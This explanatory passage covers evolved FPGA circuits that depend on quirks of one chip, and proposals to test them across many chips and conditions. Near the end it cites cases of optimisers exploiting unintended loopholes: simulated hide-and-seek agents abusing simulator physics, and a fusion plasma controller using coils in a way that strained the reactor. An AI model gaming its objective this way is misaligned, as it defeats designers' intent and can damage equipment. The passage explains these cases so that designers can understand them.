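Thompson proposed to test each circuit on about ten chips of the same model, from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages. For example, a circuit that scores 1 on the chip where it evolved and 0 on nine others would beat a circuit that scores 0.8 on all ten if both were tested only on the first chip. Averaged over all ten chips, it would lose by 0.1 to 0.8.

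Testing on ten chips one after another would extend Thompson's experiment from two weeks to nearly five months. Running all ten at once would take no longer than the original experiment, but it would require ten times as many chips, plus equipment to heat and cool them. Thompson later built a system of this kind, which he called the Evolvatron.

Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, found that newer chips have similar problems. A simple hand-designed oscillator ran at between 9.37 and 9.91 MHz on four chips of the same model, a spread of about 6 per cent. An oscillator they evolved on one chip produced no output on two others and the wrong frequency on a third. Loading a circuit took about 3.5 seconds, so a run as long as Thompson's would need ten days for loading alone. Researchers can't easily save time by dividing the population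 among several chips, because a circuit's score depends partly on the chip.

Testing under varied conditions may also lead evolution towards circuits that fit a coarser description. In a later experiment of this kind, Thompson and Layzell supplied a clock signal that circuits could use or ignore. The circuit that evolved used the clock, and a digital simulation reproduced its behaviour exactly. This makes sense because a circuit that has to work on many chips gains little from a quirk of one, but can rely on digital logic on all of them. However, the clock may explain part of the result.

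Someone still has to decide which conditions to vary. Ten chips beside the same PC could all pick up the same radio signal, and a circuit that depended on that signal would pass every test. Thompson acknowledged that success was uncertain, since nobody can test every combination of conditions.

Stricter design rules would make evolved circuits easier to understand, but Bird and Layzell point out that they would also rule out useful designs that no engineer would think of. Simulation would keep out stray radio signals, but a simulator also has flaws. Dharna and colleagues describe simulated hide-and-seek agents that learned to ride on top of boxes because the simulator let them push themselves along without touching the ground.

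Designers can also remove a resource once they know about it. Dharna and colleagues give the example of a program that learned to control the hot plasma in an experimental fusion reactor. It kept the plasma stable with magnetic coils that engineers had installed for another purpose, and using them this way put a lot of mechanical strain on the machine. The researchers removed those coils from the program's possible actions and retrained it, and the new version controlled the plasma without the strain. They could do this because the physicists who ran the reactor had recognised the danger, which the program's objective did not cover.
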